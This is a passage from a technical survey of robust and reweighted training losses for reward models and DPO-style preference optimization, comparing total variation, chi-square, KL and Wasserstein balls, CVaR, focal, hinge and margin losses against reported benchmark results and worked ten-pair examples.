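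Under total variation, the hardest pair in each batch gains weight ρ. Nearly 99% of batches of 16 contain at least one pair that the model ranks wrongly, and the extra weight then goes to such a pair. The total weight on wrongly ranked pairs is therefore about 0.235 + 0.99ρ. Once this exceeds one half, at ρ of about 0.27, the best value of m is zero, as in the earlier CVaR example with reversed labels. In the five-run averages, the models trained well at ρ = 0.2 and badly at ρ = 0.4.

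The same calculation for chi-square gives a limit of around 0.2. Mandal and colleagues tested chi-square on Gemma, in single runs without one of the training sources, and got these RewardBench averages:

| Loss | RewardBench average |
|---|---|
| Average loss | 73.0 |
| Chi-square, ρ = 0.05 | 74.1 |
| Chi-square, ρ = 0.1 | 73.4 |
| Chi-square, ρ = 0.2 | 74.5 |
| Chi-square, ρ = 0.3 | 67.5 |
| Chi-square, ρ = 0.4 | 56.5 |
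| Chi-square, ρ = 0.5 | 59.3 |

The agreement is good for such a crude calculation, but real margins vary from pair to pair, and the calculation doesn't explain why some runs at large radii trained normally. It does suggest that the usable radius depends mainly on how often the model and the recorded preferences disagree, so a dataset with cleaner labels should allow a larger radius.

Some of the failed models scored far below chance, picking the correct program in only 18% to 26% of the code pairs at chi-square ρ = 0.4. Ties could explain this. Mandal and colleagues trained in bfloat16, a low-precision number format, and the two programs in a code pair are often identical except for one bug. If all the margins have shrunk towards zero, both programs may get the same score, and a test that requires the correct one to score strictly higher would count the tie as an error.

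### Leaving out one source of training data

The chi-square runs excluded hh-rlhf, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, from training. This creates a shift between training and testing, because the reward model is tested on a kind of pair it has seen less often. Mandal and colleagues also evaluated these models on HHH-Alignment, which has about 220 comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and on MT-Bench, a set of human judgements of chat answers.

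When hh-rlhf was removed from the training data, the ordinary Gemma reward model's score on HHH-Alignment dropped from 83.3 to 78.2. The robust model trained with total variation at ρ = 0.2 scored 80.6, recovering nearly half of the drop. This gain isn't reliable, because the separate baseline for the chi-square experiments, trained with the average loss on the same filtered data, scored 79.6. The robust model beats that baseline by 1.0 point, or about two test pairs.

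The two baselines also differ on MT-Bench, where they scored 75.8 and 73.6, and on RewardBench, where they scored 73.6 and 73.0. Most of the differences between robust and ordinary training at small radii are no larger than these gaps. On MT-Bench, total variation training scored below the first baseline at every radius, but at some radii it would have beaten the second.

Among the robust losses in these filtered runs, chi-square at ρ = 0.2 scores highest on RewardBench, 1.5 points above its own baseline and 0.9 above the other baseline. The gain comes from several categories, whereas the total variation gain at ρ = 0.4 comes mostly from math-prm. Still, this is a single run, and training already fails at ρ = 0.3, so a developer who chose 0.2 would have little room for error.

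Results were no better when a different source, conversations from the Chatbot Arena website, was left out. The ordinary model scored 72.5 on RewardBench, and the total variation models scored 73.0 at ρ = 0.1, 69.2 at 0.4 and 51.8 at 0.6.

### How small a group the working radii cover

The radii that trained well are too small to guarantee much for a minority. The table uses the coverage formulas 1 − ρ for total variation and 1/(1 + 2ρ) for chi-square. The total variation rows are averages of five runs on all the data, and the chi-square rows are single runs without hh-rlhf.

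| Ball | Radius | Smallest share covered | Change in RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 90% | +0.4 |
| Total variation | 0.2 | 80% | +0.6 |
| Total variation | 0.4 | 60% | −11.3 |
| Total variation | 0.8 | 20% | −18.2 |
| Chi-square | 0.1 | 83% | +0.4 |
| Chi-square | 0.2 | 71% | +1.5 |
| Chi-square | 0.3 | 63% | −5.5 |
| Chi-square | 0.4 | 56% | −16.5 |

Suppose speakers of one dialect supply 20% of the pairs. At a total variation radius of ρ = 0.2, the guarantee covers the loss on the other 80% of pairs alone, but not the loss on the dialect's pairs alone. Covering the dialect would take ρ = 0.8, at which the Gemma models did little better than guessing, or a chi-square radius of 2, which is ten times the largest radius at which training worked well. Training on batches of 16 weakens the guarantee further because it minimizes a milder loss.

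A smaller group can still fall inside the ball if its prompts and preferences mostly resemble everyone else's. With a total variation radius of ρ = 0.2, the guarantee holds for a group of any size whose distribution of pairs overlaps with the whole dataset's by at least 80%. Such a group is usually at less risk of neglect even without the guarantee.

These formulas describe only what the ball guarantees, and a group outside the guarantee might still benefit. Unified-Feedback would allow a direct test, since the filtered runs show that each pair's source is known. A researcher could train without the source labels and then compare the loss on each source. CVaR, which has a tighter limit, would be a natural candidate, but Mandal and colleagues tested only total variation and chi-square.

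### Robust DPO and robust PPO

Mandal and colleagues also applied total variation to DPO, training for one epoch with the same two models and 400,000 pairs. They scored a language model on a test pair by checking whether it gave the better answer a higher probability than the worse one.

| Model and loss | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ordinary DPO | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
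| Gemma, ρ = 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| Gemma, ρ = 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| Gemma, ρ = 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |
| Mistral, ordinary DPO | 69.5 | 75.5 | 67.7 |
| Mistral, ρ = 0.4 | 71.5 | 80.6 | 72.1 |
| Mistral, ρ = 0.8 | 72.1 | 79.6 | 73.1 |
| Mistral, ρ = 1.0 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |

The gains for DPO are larger than for reward models, and they persist at radii that ruined most of the reward models. However, the robust DPO models also did better on Unified-Feedback's own test pairs, where the data hadn't shifted and a worst-case loss should normally lower accuracy somewhat. Ordinary DPO on Gemma scored only 60.9 on those pairs, while the ordinary Gemma reward model scored 76.5, so the DPO model had probably learned little in one epoch. The robust loss puts extra weight on hard pairs, which may simply have made the model learn faster.

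A separate RewardBench test used Gemma models trained on 20,000 pairs. Robust DPO with ρ = 1.0 raised the average score from 50.3 to 57.0, and 4.9 of those 6.7 points came from the math-prm subset. The score on that subset rose from 13.2 to 52.1, so the model went from usually choosing the wrong solution to doing about as well as chance.

For the other route, Mandal and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a language model to score well under a reward model. Robust PPO gives more weight to the prompts on which the language model earns the lowest reward, after subtracting the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Mandal and colleagues tried weighting either the rewards or the training loss, and chose the rewards because that did slightly better in early tests. Each robust run also used a reward model trained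 with the same radius, so the results reflect both changes.

The training set had only 5,000 items, and a Gemma run took about ten minutes. At a radius of ρ = 0.1, Gemma's score rose from 66.9 to 68.1 on HHH-Alignment and from 59.9 to 61.6 on MT-Bench, but at other radii all three scores stayed within about a point of ordinary PPO. Mistral's MT-Bench score rose from 31.3 to 57.8 at ρ = 0.1, but the ordinary Mistral run is a poor baseline because it failed, scoring well below the 50 that guessing would get.

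### DPO with KL and Wasserstein balls

Xu and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) had a somewhat different goal: they wanted a language model to keep working when its users' preferences differ from those in the training data. Their KL version, KLDPO, weights pairs by exponential tilting at a fixed temperature. The GPUs first exchange their losses, so the weights cover the full batch of 128 pairs.

Their other version, WDPO, uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the data points of one distribution to turn it into another. An adversary with a Wasserstein ball can therefore alter the prompts and answers slightly, instead of only changing their weights. Finding the worst alteration directly would be very expensive, so Xu and colleagues use an approximation from earlier work:

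average loss + ρ × √(mean of ‖∇ℓ_i‖²).

Here ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the pair loss with respect to the text, so the second term penalizes a model whose losses change sharply when the text changes a little. By the chain rule, the length of this gradient is σ(−m) times the length of the margin's gradient. The penalty is therefore largest on hard pairs whose margins are sensitive to small changes in the text.

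Text consists of discrete tokens, so the loss has no gradient with respect to the words. Xu and colleagues instead differentiate with respect to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. They also drop the square root, because estimating it from a few pairs per GPU is too noisy, and add ρ‖∇ℓ_i‖² to each pair's loss instead. They justify this by noting that √x is less than x, but that holds only when x is above 1, so when the gradients are small, the new penalty is weaker than the one it replaces.

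The approximation holds for a radius that shrinks like 1/√n as the dataset grows. Like the shrinking chi-square ball of Duchi and Namkoong, a ball with this radius gives little protection against a lasting change in the user population. WDPO also needs two gradient computations per step, so Xu and colleagues used only KLDPO on their largest model.

They prove that the parameters of a simple log-linear language model converge to the best robust parameters at a rate of n^(−1/4) for both methods, compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. At these rates, halving the error would take sixteen times as much data for the robust methods and four times as much for DPO. They leave open whether a better analysis could improve the robust rate.

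### Shifted preferences

Xu and colleagues' most controlled test of a preference shift was an artificial experiment with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They trained a classifier to score texts for emotions and used a mixture of 10% anger and 90% fear to label pairs of generated texts. They then evaluated the language models on mixtures with increasing amounts of anger. Ordinary DPO did best close to the training mixture, but its performance dropped considerably as the share of anger grew, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed stable.

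Their second test used Llama-3.2-1B and ArmoRM, a reward model that scores answers on 19 qualities. They labelled the training pairs by an equal mixture of two qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity, and tried three such mixtures. They then evaluated the models on four qualities and ArmoRM's overall score. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five measures with all three mixtures. In two of the three cases, the measures included a quality used to label the training pairs, so robustness to a shift can't be the whole explanation. DPO may have overfitted during the four epochs of training.

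### Scores on general benchmarks

In the third experiment, Xu and colleagues trained three Llama models on prompts from HelpSteer2. Each model wrote ten answers per prompt, and ArmoRM picked the best and worst as the chosen and rejected answers. The researchers then tested the models on six public benchmarks: IFEval (following checkable instructions), BBH (difficult reasoning puzzles), MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science), MUSR (reasoning about long stories) and MMLU (broad knowledge). Scores range from 0 to 1.

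| Model and loss | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MUSR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO, two epochs | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 1B, KLDPO, τ = 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 1B, WDPO, ρ = 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 3B, KLDPO, τ = 0.005 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
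| 3B, WDPO, ρ = 0.005 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 8B, KLDPO, τ = 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

KLDPO's gains on IFEval, and on MATH for the two larger models, are too large to dismiss as noise, even without error bars. Its other changes are mostly 0.01 or 0.02. The largest of these are on the 8B model, which gained 0.04 on MMLU but lost 0.08 on MUSR. WDPO raised the IFEval score by 0.04 for the 1B model and 0.07 for the 3B model, and changed the other scores by at most 0.02.

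It is less clear that KLDPO improved the models. The 8B model scored 0.03 on MATH after ordinary DPO, less than the 3B model's 0.08, which suggests that DPO damaged it. Longer training did more damage, lowering the 8B model's IFEval score from 0.62 after two epochs to 0.53 after four. The comparison includes no scores for the models before this training, so KLDPO may only have done less harm than DPO.

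The temperature suggests how it could do less harm. Near a margin of 0, the pair loss falls by about half of any increase in the margin, so the tilted weight is roughly proportional to e^(−m/(2τ)). The Llama experiments used β = 0.01, so the margin is 0.01 times the difference in log-probability gains between the chosen and rejected answers. At τ = 0.005 the weight becomes e^(−difference), and a pair whose difference is 5 larger gets about 1/150 of the weight. Pairs that the model has already learned then hardly affect training, much as if DPO had stopped early on each of them. If this is the main reason for the gains, ordinary DPO with fewer steps might achieve something similar, but the comparison includes no stopping point earlier than two epochs.

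The labels in this experiment also suit a robust loss. ArmoRM chose the best and worst of ten answers, so it would probably reverse few of these preferences, and a high loss mostly means that the language model hasn't learned the pair yet. Unified-Feedback contains the errors and disagreements of many annotators, and large radii usually ruined reward models there. Clean labels can't be the whole explanation, though, because Mandal and colleagues also improved results with robust DPO at large radii on Unified-Feedback.

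## Focal and margin losses as ways of weighting pairs

A developer can also reweight pairs without an uncertainty ball, by changing the per-pair loss. Each pair's weight then depends only on its own margin. There is no inner problem to solve, and the average loss over small batches equals the average over the dataset, so training on batches no longer changes the objective.

### The focal pair loss

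Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed focal loss for programs that find objects in photographs. Such a program checks about 100,000 positions per image, and nearly all of them contain only background. Each background position has a small loss, but together they can outweigh the few positions with an object. With p = σ(m), the same loss for a preference pair is

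focal pair loss = (1 − p)^γ × (−log p).

The second part is the ordinary pair loss, and setting γ = 0 leaves it unchanged. The factor in front of it is close to 1 for pairs the model ranks badly wrong and close to 0 for pairs it confidently ranks correctly.

The factor also depends on the margin, so the gradient has two parts. Since p changes with m at the rate p(1 − p), the product rule gives a push on the margin of

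(1 − p)^γ × [ (1 − p) + γ p (−log p) ].

The first term in the brackets is the ordinary gradient factor σ(−m). The second comes from the factor itself, because a higher margin also makes the pair count less. For γ = 2, the setting that worked best for Lin and colleagues, the ten-pair batch gives:

| Pair | Margin | Factor (1 − p)² | Push under the pair loss | Push under focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
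| 1 | 3 | 0.002 | 0.047 | 0.0003 |
| 3 and 4 | 2 | 0.014 | 0.119 | 0.005 |
| 6 and 7 | 1 | 0.072 | 0.269 | 0.053 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.143 | 0.378 | 0.138 |
| 9 | −1 | 0.534 | 0.731 | 0.768 |
| 10 | −2 | 0.776 | 0.881 | 1.077 |

Pair nine's share of the total push rises from 24% to 36%, and pair ten's from 29% to 51%. Both get a stronger push than under the ordinary loss, even though the focal factor is below 1. The push peaks at about 1.13 near a margin of −2.8 and falls back towards 1 as the margin becomes more negative, so the focal loss isn't convex in the margin.

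Focal loss raised one detector's average precision (an accuracy score from 0 to 100) from 31.1 to 34.0. Lin and colleagues also compared it with a method that builds each batch from the highest-loss examples and discards the rest, much as CVaR does. With a larger network, focal loss scored 36.0 and the best version of that method scored 32.8. Preference data is different from detection data, though. Detection has around a thousand easy background positions for every object, whereas the ordinary Gemma reward model of Mandal and colleagues ranked almost a quarter of its test pairs in the opposite order to their labels.

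Lin and colleagues say that focal loss does the opposite of a robust loss. They mean "robust" in the older statistical sense, in which a robust loss reduces the influence of outliers. A distributionally robust loss increases their influence, as focal loss does.

### How close the focal factor comes to a worst-case weight

*Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (2021) groups CVaR and focal loss as methods that concentrate on the hardest examples at each step. Both do put more weight on harder pairs. Since p = e^(−ℓ), the focal factor is (1 − e^(−ℓ))^γ, which always increases with the pair loss ℓ.

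For easy pairs, the focal factor also has roughly the same shape as the robust weights. When ℓ is small, the factor is roughly ℓ^γ, and weights in the Cressie–Read family are proportional to (ℓ − η)+ raised to the power 1/(k − 1). A focal loss with γ = 1 therefore weights easy pairs like a chi-square ball whose threshold η is zero, and γ = 2 corresponds to k = 1.5. With γ = 2 and a margin of 2, the approximation gives 0.016 and the exact factor is 0.014.

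Focal loss stops resembling KL tilting on hard pairs, because the focal factor levels off at 1. With γ = 2, the gradient of the focal loss with respect to the margin is about 7% smaller at a margin of −10 than at −2, whereas KL tilting at τ = 1 would make it thousands of times larger. Focal loss therefore keeps a few extreme pairs from dominating training, which is an advantage over tilting if some of them have reversed labels.

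Focal weights also have no fixed sum, whereas the weights from a ball always add up to 1. If every margin in a batch is 2, each loss gets a factor of 0.014 and the whole batch hardly moves the model. When the focal factors for the ten-pair batch are rescaled to add up to 1, their chi-square divergence from equal weights is 1.15, which is the radius of the smallest ball that contains them. If every loss halved, this divergence would rise to 1.55, but the weights from a ball of fixed radius would stay the same.

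No fixed radius describes a focal loss, and the coverage guarantee for subpopulations doesn't apply to it. The average focal loss of the batch is 0.248, less than half the average pair loss of 0.512, so it can't be an upper bound on a group's mean pair loss. A developer can use focal loss to give hard pairs more relative weight, but γ doesn't correspond to the smallest share of the population that is protected.

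Long training probably weakens the effect of focal loss's weighting, as it does for other weights. At large margins the loss is roughly e^(−(γ+1)m), so its tail is still exponential. Zhai and colleagues rely on this property to show that weights stop mattering once a flexible model fits every pair.

### CVaR as a cut-off on the margin

Under the threshold version of CVaR, a pair counts only if its loss exceeds η. Since the loss falls as the margin rises, this is a condition on the margin. Solving log(1 + e^(−m)) > η for m gives

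m < −log(e^η − 1).

On the ten-pair batch at α = 0.2, the cut-off lies between 0.5 and −1, the margins of pairs eight and nine. The formula works for any ball whose objective has a positive threshold. For example, the chi-square ball with ρ = 2 gives no weight to pairs with margins above 0.87 on this batch.

The best-known loss with a margin cut-off is the hinge loss, max(0, δ − m), where the developer fixes the target δ. CVaR's cut-off moves with the margins. Suppose training raises all ten margins by 3, so that every margin is at least 1. A hinge loss with δ = 1 is then zero on the whole batch, and training stops. CVaR at α = 0.2 still trains on pairs nine and ten, because its cut-off has also risen by 3.

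Inside the cut-off, a hinge loss gives every pair a weight of 1, however wrong the model is, while CVaR keeps the logistic factor σ(−m), so pair ten gets slightly more weight than pair nine.

### The ν-support vector machine

A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible. One version, which adjusts its margin target automatically, minimizes a CVaR.

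Take a linear reward model, whose score is the product of a weight vector w with a fixed list of features of the answer. The margin of a pair is then linear in w. For preference pairs, the ν-support vector machine minimizes

½‖w‖² − νρ + mean of (ρ − m_i)+

over both w and ρ, where ρ is the margin target (not the radius of a ball here) and ν is a number between 0 and 1. Writing η for −ρ turns the last two terms into

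ν × [ η + (1/ν) × mean of ((−m_i) − η)+ ].

With the best η, the bracket is the CVaR of −m at level ν. *Support Vector Regression* (2022) applies the same step to regression. The developer therefore chooses a fraction of pairs, and the optimization sets the target to the matching quantile of the margins.

Takeda and Sugiyama (2008), in *ν-Support Vector Machine as Conditional Value-at-Risk Minimization*, proved that CVaR minimization is equivalent to an extended ν-SVM that fixes the length of w at 1 and allows the target to be negative. Gotoh and Takeda (2004), in *A Linear Classification Model Based on Conditional Geometric Score*, had already linked a CVaR-based classifier to the ν-SVM under some parameter settings. These results concern the CVaR of the negative margin, not of the logistic pair loss. The two losses rank pairs in the same order, so for a given model they select the same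 tail. However, the ν-SVM, like the hinge loss, weights every pair in the tail equally, while the logistic loss does not.

In the older literature, the fraction ν is an upper limit on the share of examples that fall short of the target and a lower limit on the share that determine the solution. Takeda and Sugiyama also show that if the target is positive, the error rate on new examples is, with high probability, at most ν plus a term that shrinks as the amount of data grows.

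When ν is too small for the data, the best solution to the ordinary ν-SVM is w = 0, which means a reward model scores every answer the same. This is the collapse in the earlier example with 10% of labels reversed, where it happens for every ν below 0.2.

Fixing the length of w prevents this collapse. In the same example, if the margins must all have size 1, the correct ranking has a lower CVaR than the reverse ranking for every ν above 0.1. So the extended machine keeps the correct ranking for ν between 0.1 and 0.2, where the ordinary one collapses. Takeda and Sugiyama cite experiments by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues in which the extended machine at these small values of ν often did better on new data than the ordinary one did at larger values. However, fixing the length makes the optimization problem non-convex. A developer could try fixing the spread of a neural reward model's scores in the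 same way, which would at least make the collapse impossible.

### Fixed margin targets

*Wasserstein Robust Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2021) shows that an SVM with the hinge loss is the CVaR approximation to minimizing the share of misclassified examples. For preference pairs, if the hardest fraction α of the pairs has a mean margin of at least zero, the model ranks at most a fraction α wrongly. In the ten-pair batch, the smallest such fraction is 53.3%, which is also the lowest average hinge loss (with δ = 1) that any rescaling of the ten margins can reach. The true share of wrongly ranked pairs is 20%, so 53.3% is a valid but loose upper bound.

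A fixed target margin also discards information about how strongly people prefer an answer. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) applies the hinge loss to the score difference and extends it to labels between 0 and 1, such as the share of annotators who chose an answer. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A and δ = 1. For a margin m between −1 and 1, the loss is 0.6(1 − m) + 0.4(1 + m) = 1 − 0.2m, which is lowest at m = 1. The best margin is also 1 when 95% prefer A. With the ordinary pair loss, the best margin would be 0.41 at 60% and 2.94 at 95%.

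A softer way to set a target is to shift the logistic loss:

offset loss = log(1 + e^(δ − m)), with a push of σ(δ − m).

Two relatives of DPO use a margin δ. SimPO uses one fixed δ for all pairs and scores answers by their length-adjusted log-probability, without a reference model. DPO with an offset sets a separate δ for each pair from recorded reward values. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) argues for margins in reward models because the ordinary loss is sensitive to noise and a model that doesn't account for the distance between two answers may overfit.

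Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *FocalPO* that the margin terms in SimPO and DPO with an offset reduce the emphasis on hard pairs, although one might expect a margin target to increase it. The table shows why, using the shares of the total push on the ten-pair batch.

| Loss | Pairs 1 to 8 together | Pair 9 | Pair 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset, δ = 1 | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| Average pair loss (δ = 0) | 47% | 24% | 29% |
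| Offset, δ = −1 | 34% | 27% | 39% |
| Hinge, δ = 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Focal, γ = 2 | 13% | 36% | 51% |
| KL tilting, τ = 1 | 16% | 23% | 61% |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0% | 45% | 55% |

A positive offset raises the push most for pairs that the model already ranks correctly, because their push starts furthest below the limit of 1. As δ grows, all pairs push equally. As δ becomes very negative, the push becomes proportional to e^(−m), which is exactly KL tilting at τ = 1. The offset loss therefore connects the average loss to a worst-case loss, but only when the offset is negative, and SimPO uses a positive one.

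Lin and colleagues also trained their detectors with a steeper, shifted logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−γm−β))/γ. With γ = 4 and no shift it scored 33.9, close to focal loss's 34.0, and they conclude that the exact form matters little as long as the loss gives less weight to well-classified examples. A reward model can partly undo the change in steepness, since dividing all its scores by 4 gives back the ordinary loss up to a constant factor.

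### Eight losses on the same reward model

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, compared pair losses by training Gemma-2-27B as a reward model on about 82,000 preference pairs and changing only the loss. They trained each model for two epochs with 128 pairs per batch and scored it on RewardBench.

| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
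| Ordinary pair loss | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Ordinary pair loss with a temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered logarithm | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| Squared distance from a margin target | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
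| Cross-entropy on each answer separately | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

Focal loss gained 0.4 points on both Chat-Hard and Reasoning and lost 1.5 on Chat. One would expect this pattern from a loss that shifts weight from easy pairs to hard ones, but the changes are tiny. Only the last loss, which doesn't compare the two answers, clearly failed.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues took the "focal with penalty" loss from the InternLM2 reward models. It multiplies the ordinary loss by [1 − 2 max(p − ½, 0)]^γ. This factor is 1 for a wrongly ranked pair, which leaves the loss unchanged, and 2^γ times the focal factor for a correctly ranked pair. At γ = 2 the push therefore jumps from 0.50 just below a tie to 1.19 just above it, so the pairs that the model barely gets right get the strongest push. On the ten-pair batch, pairs nine and ten get 27% and 33% of the total push, a much milder emphasis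 than under plain focal loss.

After Liu, Zeng and colleagues learned that about 5,000 training prompts might overlap with RewardBench, they removed the affected pairs and retrained with the ordinary loss. The average rose from 93.8 to 94.3, Chat-Hard fell from 91.4 to 89.9 and Reasoning rose from 96.1 to 98.1. Each of these changes is larger than the gap between focal and ordinary loss in the same column, so that gap could be noise and doesn't show that either loss is better.

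The training data also left little room for a focal loss to help. For almost three quarters of the pairs, ArmoRM had picked the best and worst of five answers, which probably makes most of the preferences clear. For the safety pairs, Liu, Zeng and colleagues first added a large set of adversarial prompts and found that it hurt the model's general judgement more than it improved safety. They then kept only the adversarial pairs that an earlier version of the reward model had already ranked correctly. Safety improved, and performance elsewhere barely fell. Dropping every hard pair from a source is the opposite of what CVaR does, and here it worked better than keeping them all.

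Later work hasn't settled the question. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) compared five losses on a small reward model that reads a language model's internal states, and found that the hinge and DPO losses sometimes beat cross-entropy. However, its hinge loss applies to the score of a single answer, not to the margin between two. *AdaJudge* (2026) trains a reward model with a focal pair loss and also weights each pair by the square root of the preference strength. Because it combines several changes, it is weak evidence for any one of them.

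### More weight on the easier pairs

Liu, Yu and colleagues turn focal loss around. Their starting point is a finding by Chen and colleagues that DPO rarely corrects pairs that the language model ranked wrongly before training, although its gradient emphasizes them. If the model can't learn these pairs anyway, their weight is wasted. FocalPO multiplies the DPO pair loss by p^γ, which is small for badly ranked pairs. The push becomes

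σ(−m) × p^γ × (1 − γℓ).

With γ = 0.05, the value in their main experiments, pair ten keeps 80% of its ordinary push, pair nine keeps 87%, and the pairs at a margin of 2 keep 99%. The push changes sign once ℓ exceeds 1/γ = 20, so training would lower such a pair's margin further, but few pairs are likely to reach a margin of −20.

Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B were trained for one epoch and tested on Alpaca Eval 2.0 (805 instructions) and Arena-Hard (500 prompts). A GPT-4 model compared each answer with a reference answer, and the scores are win percentages.

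| Model and loss | Alpaca Eval | Alpaca Eval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPO | 47.5 | 48.2 | 33.1 |
| Llama, SimPO | 47.5 | 53.7 | 33.8 |
| Llama, FocalPO | 49.8 | 54.7 | 34.6 |
| Mistral, DPO | 18.6 | 20.6 | 16.4 |
| Mistral, SimPO | 21.4 | 21.5 | 17.0 |
| Mistral, FocalPO | 20.1 | 22.5 | 17.1 |

FocalPO beats DPO in all six comparisons, by 6.5 points in one. Most of the other gains are about two points or less, and with 805 instructions a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.8 points. So small a γ also seems unlikely to matter much. The factor by which it multiplies a pair's DPO weight is only 5% smaller at a margin of −0.5 than at 0.5. Unless many margins were far below zero, some of the gain probably has another cause.

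The FocalPO paper also tested the usual focal factor, (1 − p)^γ with γ = 1, which did worse than DPO. This is the most direct evidence against emphasizing hard pairs in DPO, but this factor changes the weights much more than FocalPO does. It gives the pair at −0.5 a weight 47% higher than the pair at 0.5, whereas FocalPO gives it a weight 5% lower. The test suggests that a strong emphasis on hard pairs hurts, but a mild emphasis remains untested.

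Xu and colleagues found the opposite with KLDPO. Noisy labels don't obviously explain the conflict, because ArmoRM labelled the pairs for their Llama models and for the FocalPO Llama model. The length of training might explain it, because the DPO runs that KLDPO beat lasted two or more epochs, and after a single epoch there is less overtraining to prevent.

### A separate scale for each pair

*Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies a KL ball to one pair at a time. An adversary divides a weight of 1 between a penalty of −m, for the recorded order, and a penalty of 0. It maximizes the weighted penalty minus τ₀ times the KL divergence from an even split. With τ₀ = 1 and no limit on the divergence, the maximum is log(1 + e^(−m)) − log 2, so the ordinary pair loss is already a worst-case loss, apart from a constant.

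Limiting the divergence to ρ₀ adds a scale τ for every pair, and the loss becomes

min over τ ≥ τ₀ of [ τ log(1 + e^(−m/τ)) + ρτ ], where ρ = ρ₀ − log 2.

They also cap the scale at τ_max. Every split is within log 2 of the even split, so the cap has an effect only if ρ is negative.

For example, suppose ρ = −0.4, τ₀ = 0.1 and τ_max = 5. Between the two bounds, the best τ is |m|/1.84. The push σ(−m/τ) is then 0.137 for every correctly ranked pair and 0.863 for every wrongly ranked one, when |m| is between 0.18 and 9.2. So the loss is nearly two straight lines. On the ten-pair batch, pairs nine and ten each get 31% of the total push. An easy pair with a margin of 3 gets almost three times its ordinary push, while pair eight, with a margin of 0.5, gets about a third of its ordinary push.

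Hong and colleagues want the scores to reflect how strong each preference is. Under the settings above, the best margin is 11.0 instead of 2.20 when 90% of annotators agree about a pair, and 0.08 instead of 0.85 when 70% agree. The switch from the lower to the upper bound happens abruptly at about 86% agreement, and a variant with a quadratic penalty on τ makes it gradual. They call this aim "orthogonal" to distributional robustness, and the method does not protect any subpopulation, because each pair has its own ball and no weight moves between pairs.

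Their experiments bear on the earlier question of whether two reward models that rank pairs equally well can still train different behaviour. On three simulated robots, with ten runs each and labels computed from the true reward, the new loss raised the best policy's return from 2,724 to 2,875, from 2,918 to 3,177 and from 1,325 to 1,692. The reward models' accuracy changed by less than one point. When Hong and colleagues instead picked the reward model with the highest accuracy, as a developer without the true reward would have to, the third robot's return was 1,135, against 745 for the ordinary loss. These tests had no wrong labels, so they don't show how well the method works on pairs like pair ten.

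In DPO on Llama-2 7B, the learned scales rose with the confidence annotators had recorded for their choices, although training didn't use those records. On dialogue, with Claude 2 as the judge, the quadratic version won 56.0% of comparisons against the starting model, compared with 53.4% for ordinary DPO. The language models' accuracy on held-out preferences was 53.6% and 54.4%, barely better than guessing, so the higher win rate didn't come from ranking pairs better.

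## Why a mislabelled pair looks like a minority pair

In the ten-pair batch, the losses alone can't distinguish pair nine, which is rare but correctly labelled, from pair ten, whose label is reversed. A different formula wouldn't change this, as an example with a single comparison shows.

### One comparison, a hundred labels

Suppose a hundred annotators compare the same two answers to a prompt. Eighty choose answer A and twenty choose answer B. The twenty may really prefer B, perhaps because A is long and they like short answers. It is also possible that all hundred prefer A and twenty of them clicked the wrong button.

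The dataset has the same hundred rows in both cases, so a training procedure that reads only the prompt, the answers and the labels produces the same reward model. This holds for the average loss, CVaR and any other loss.

Let m be the margin in favour of A, and let w be the total weight on the twenty B labels. The weighted loss is

(1 − w) log(1 + e^(−m)) + w log(1 + e^m),

and its derivative with respect to m is σ(m) − (1 − w), so the best margin is

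m = log((1 − w)/w) as long as w is below one half.

Equal weights give w = 0.2. When m is positive, the B labels have the higher loss, so the adversary raises their weight w. If it can raise w to one half, any positive margin adds more loss on the B labels than it removes on the A labels. A negative margin gives the A labels the higher loss and is worse still, so the best margin is zero.

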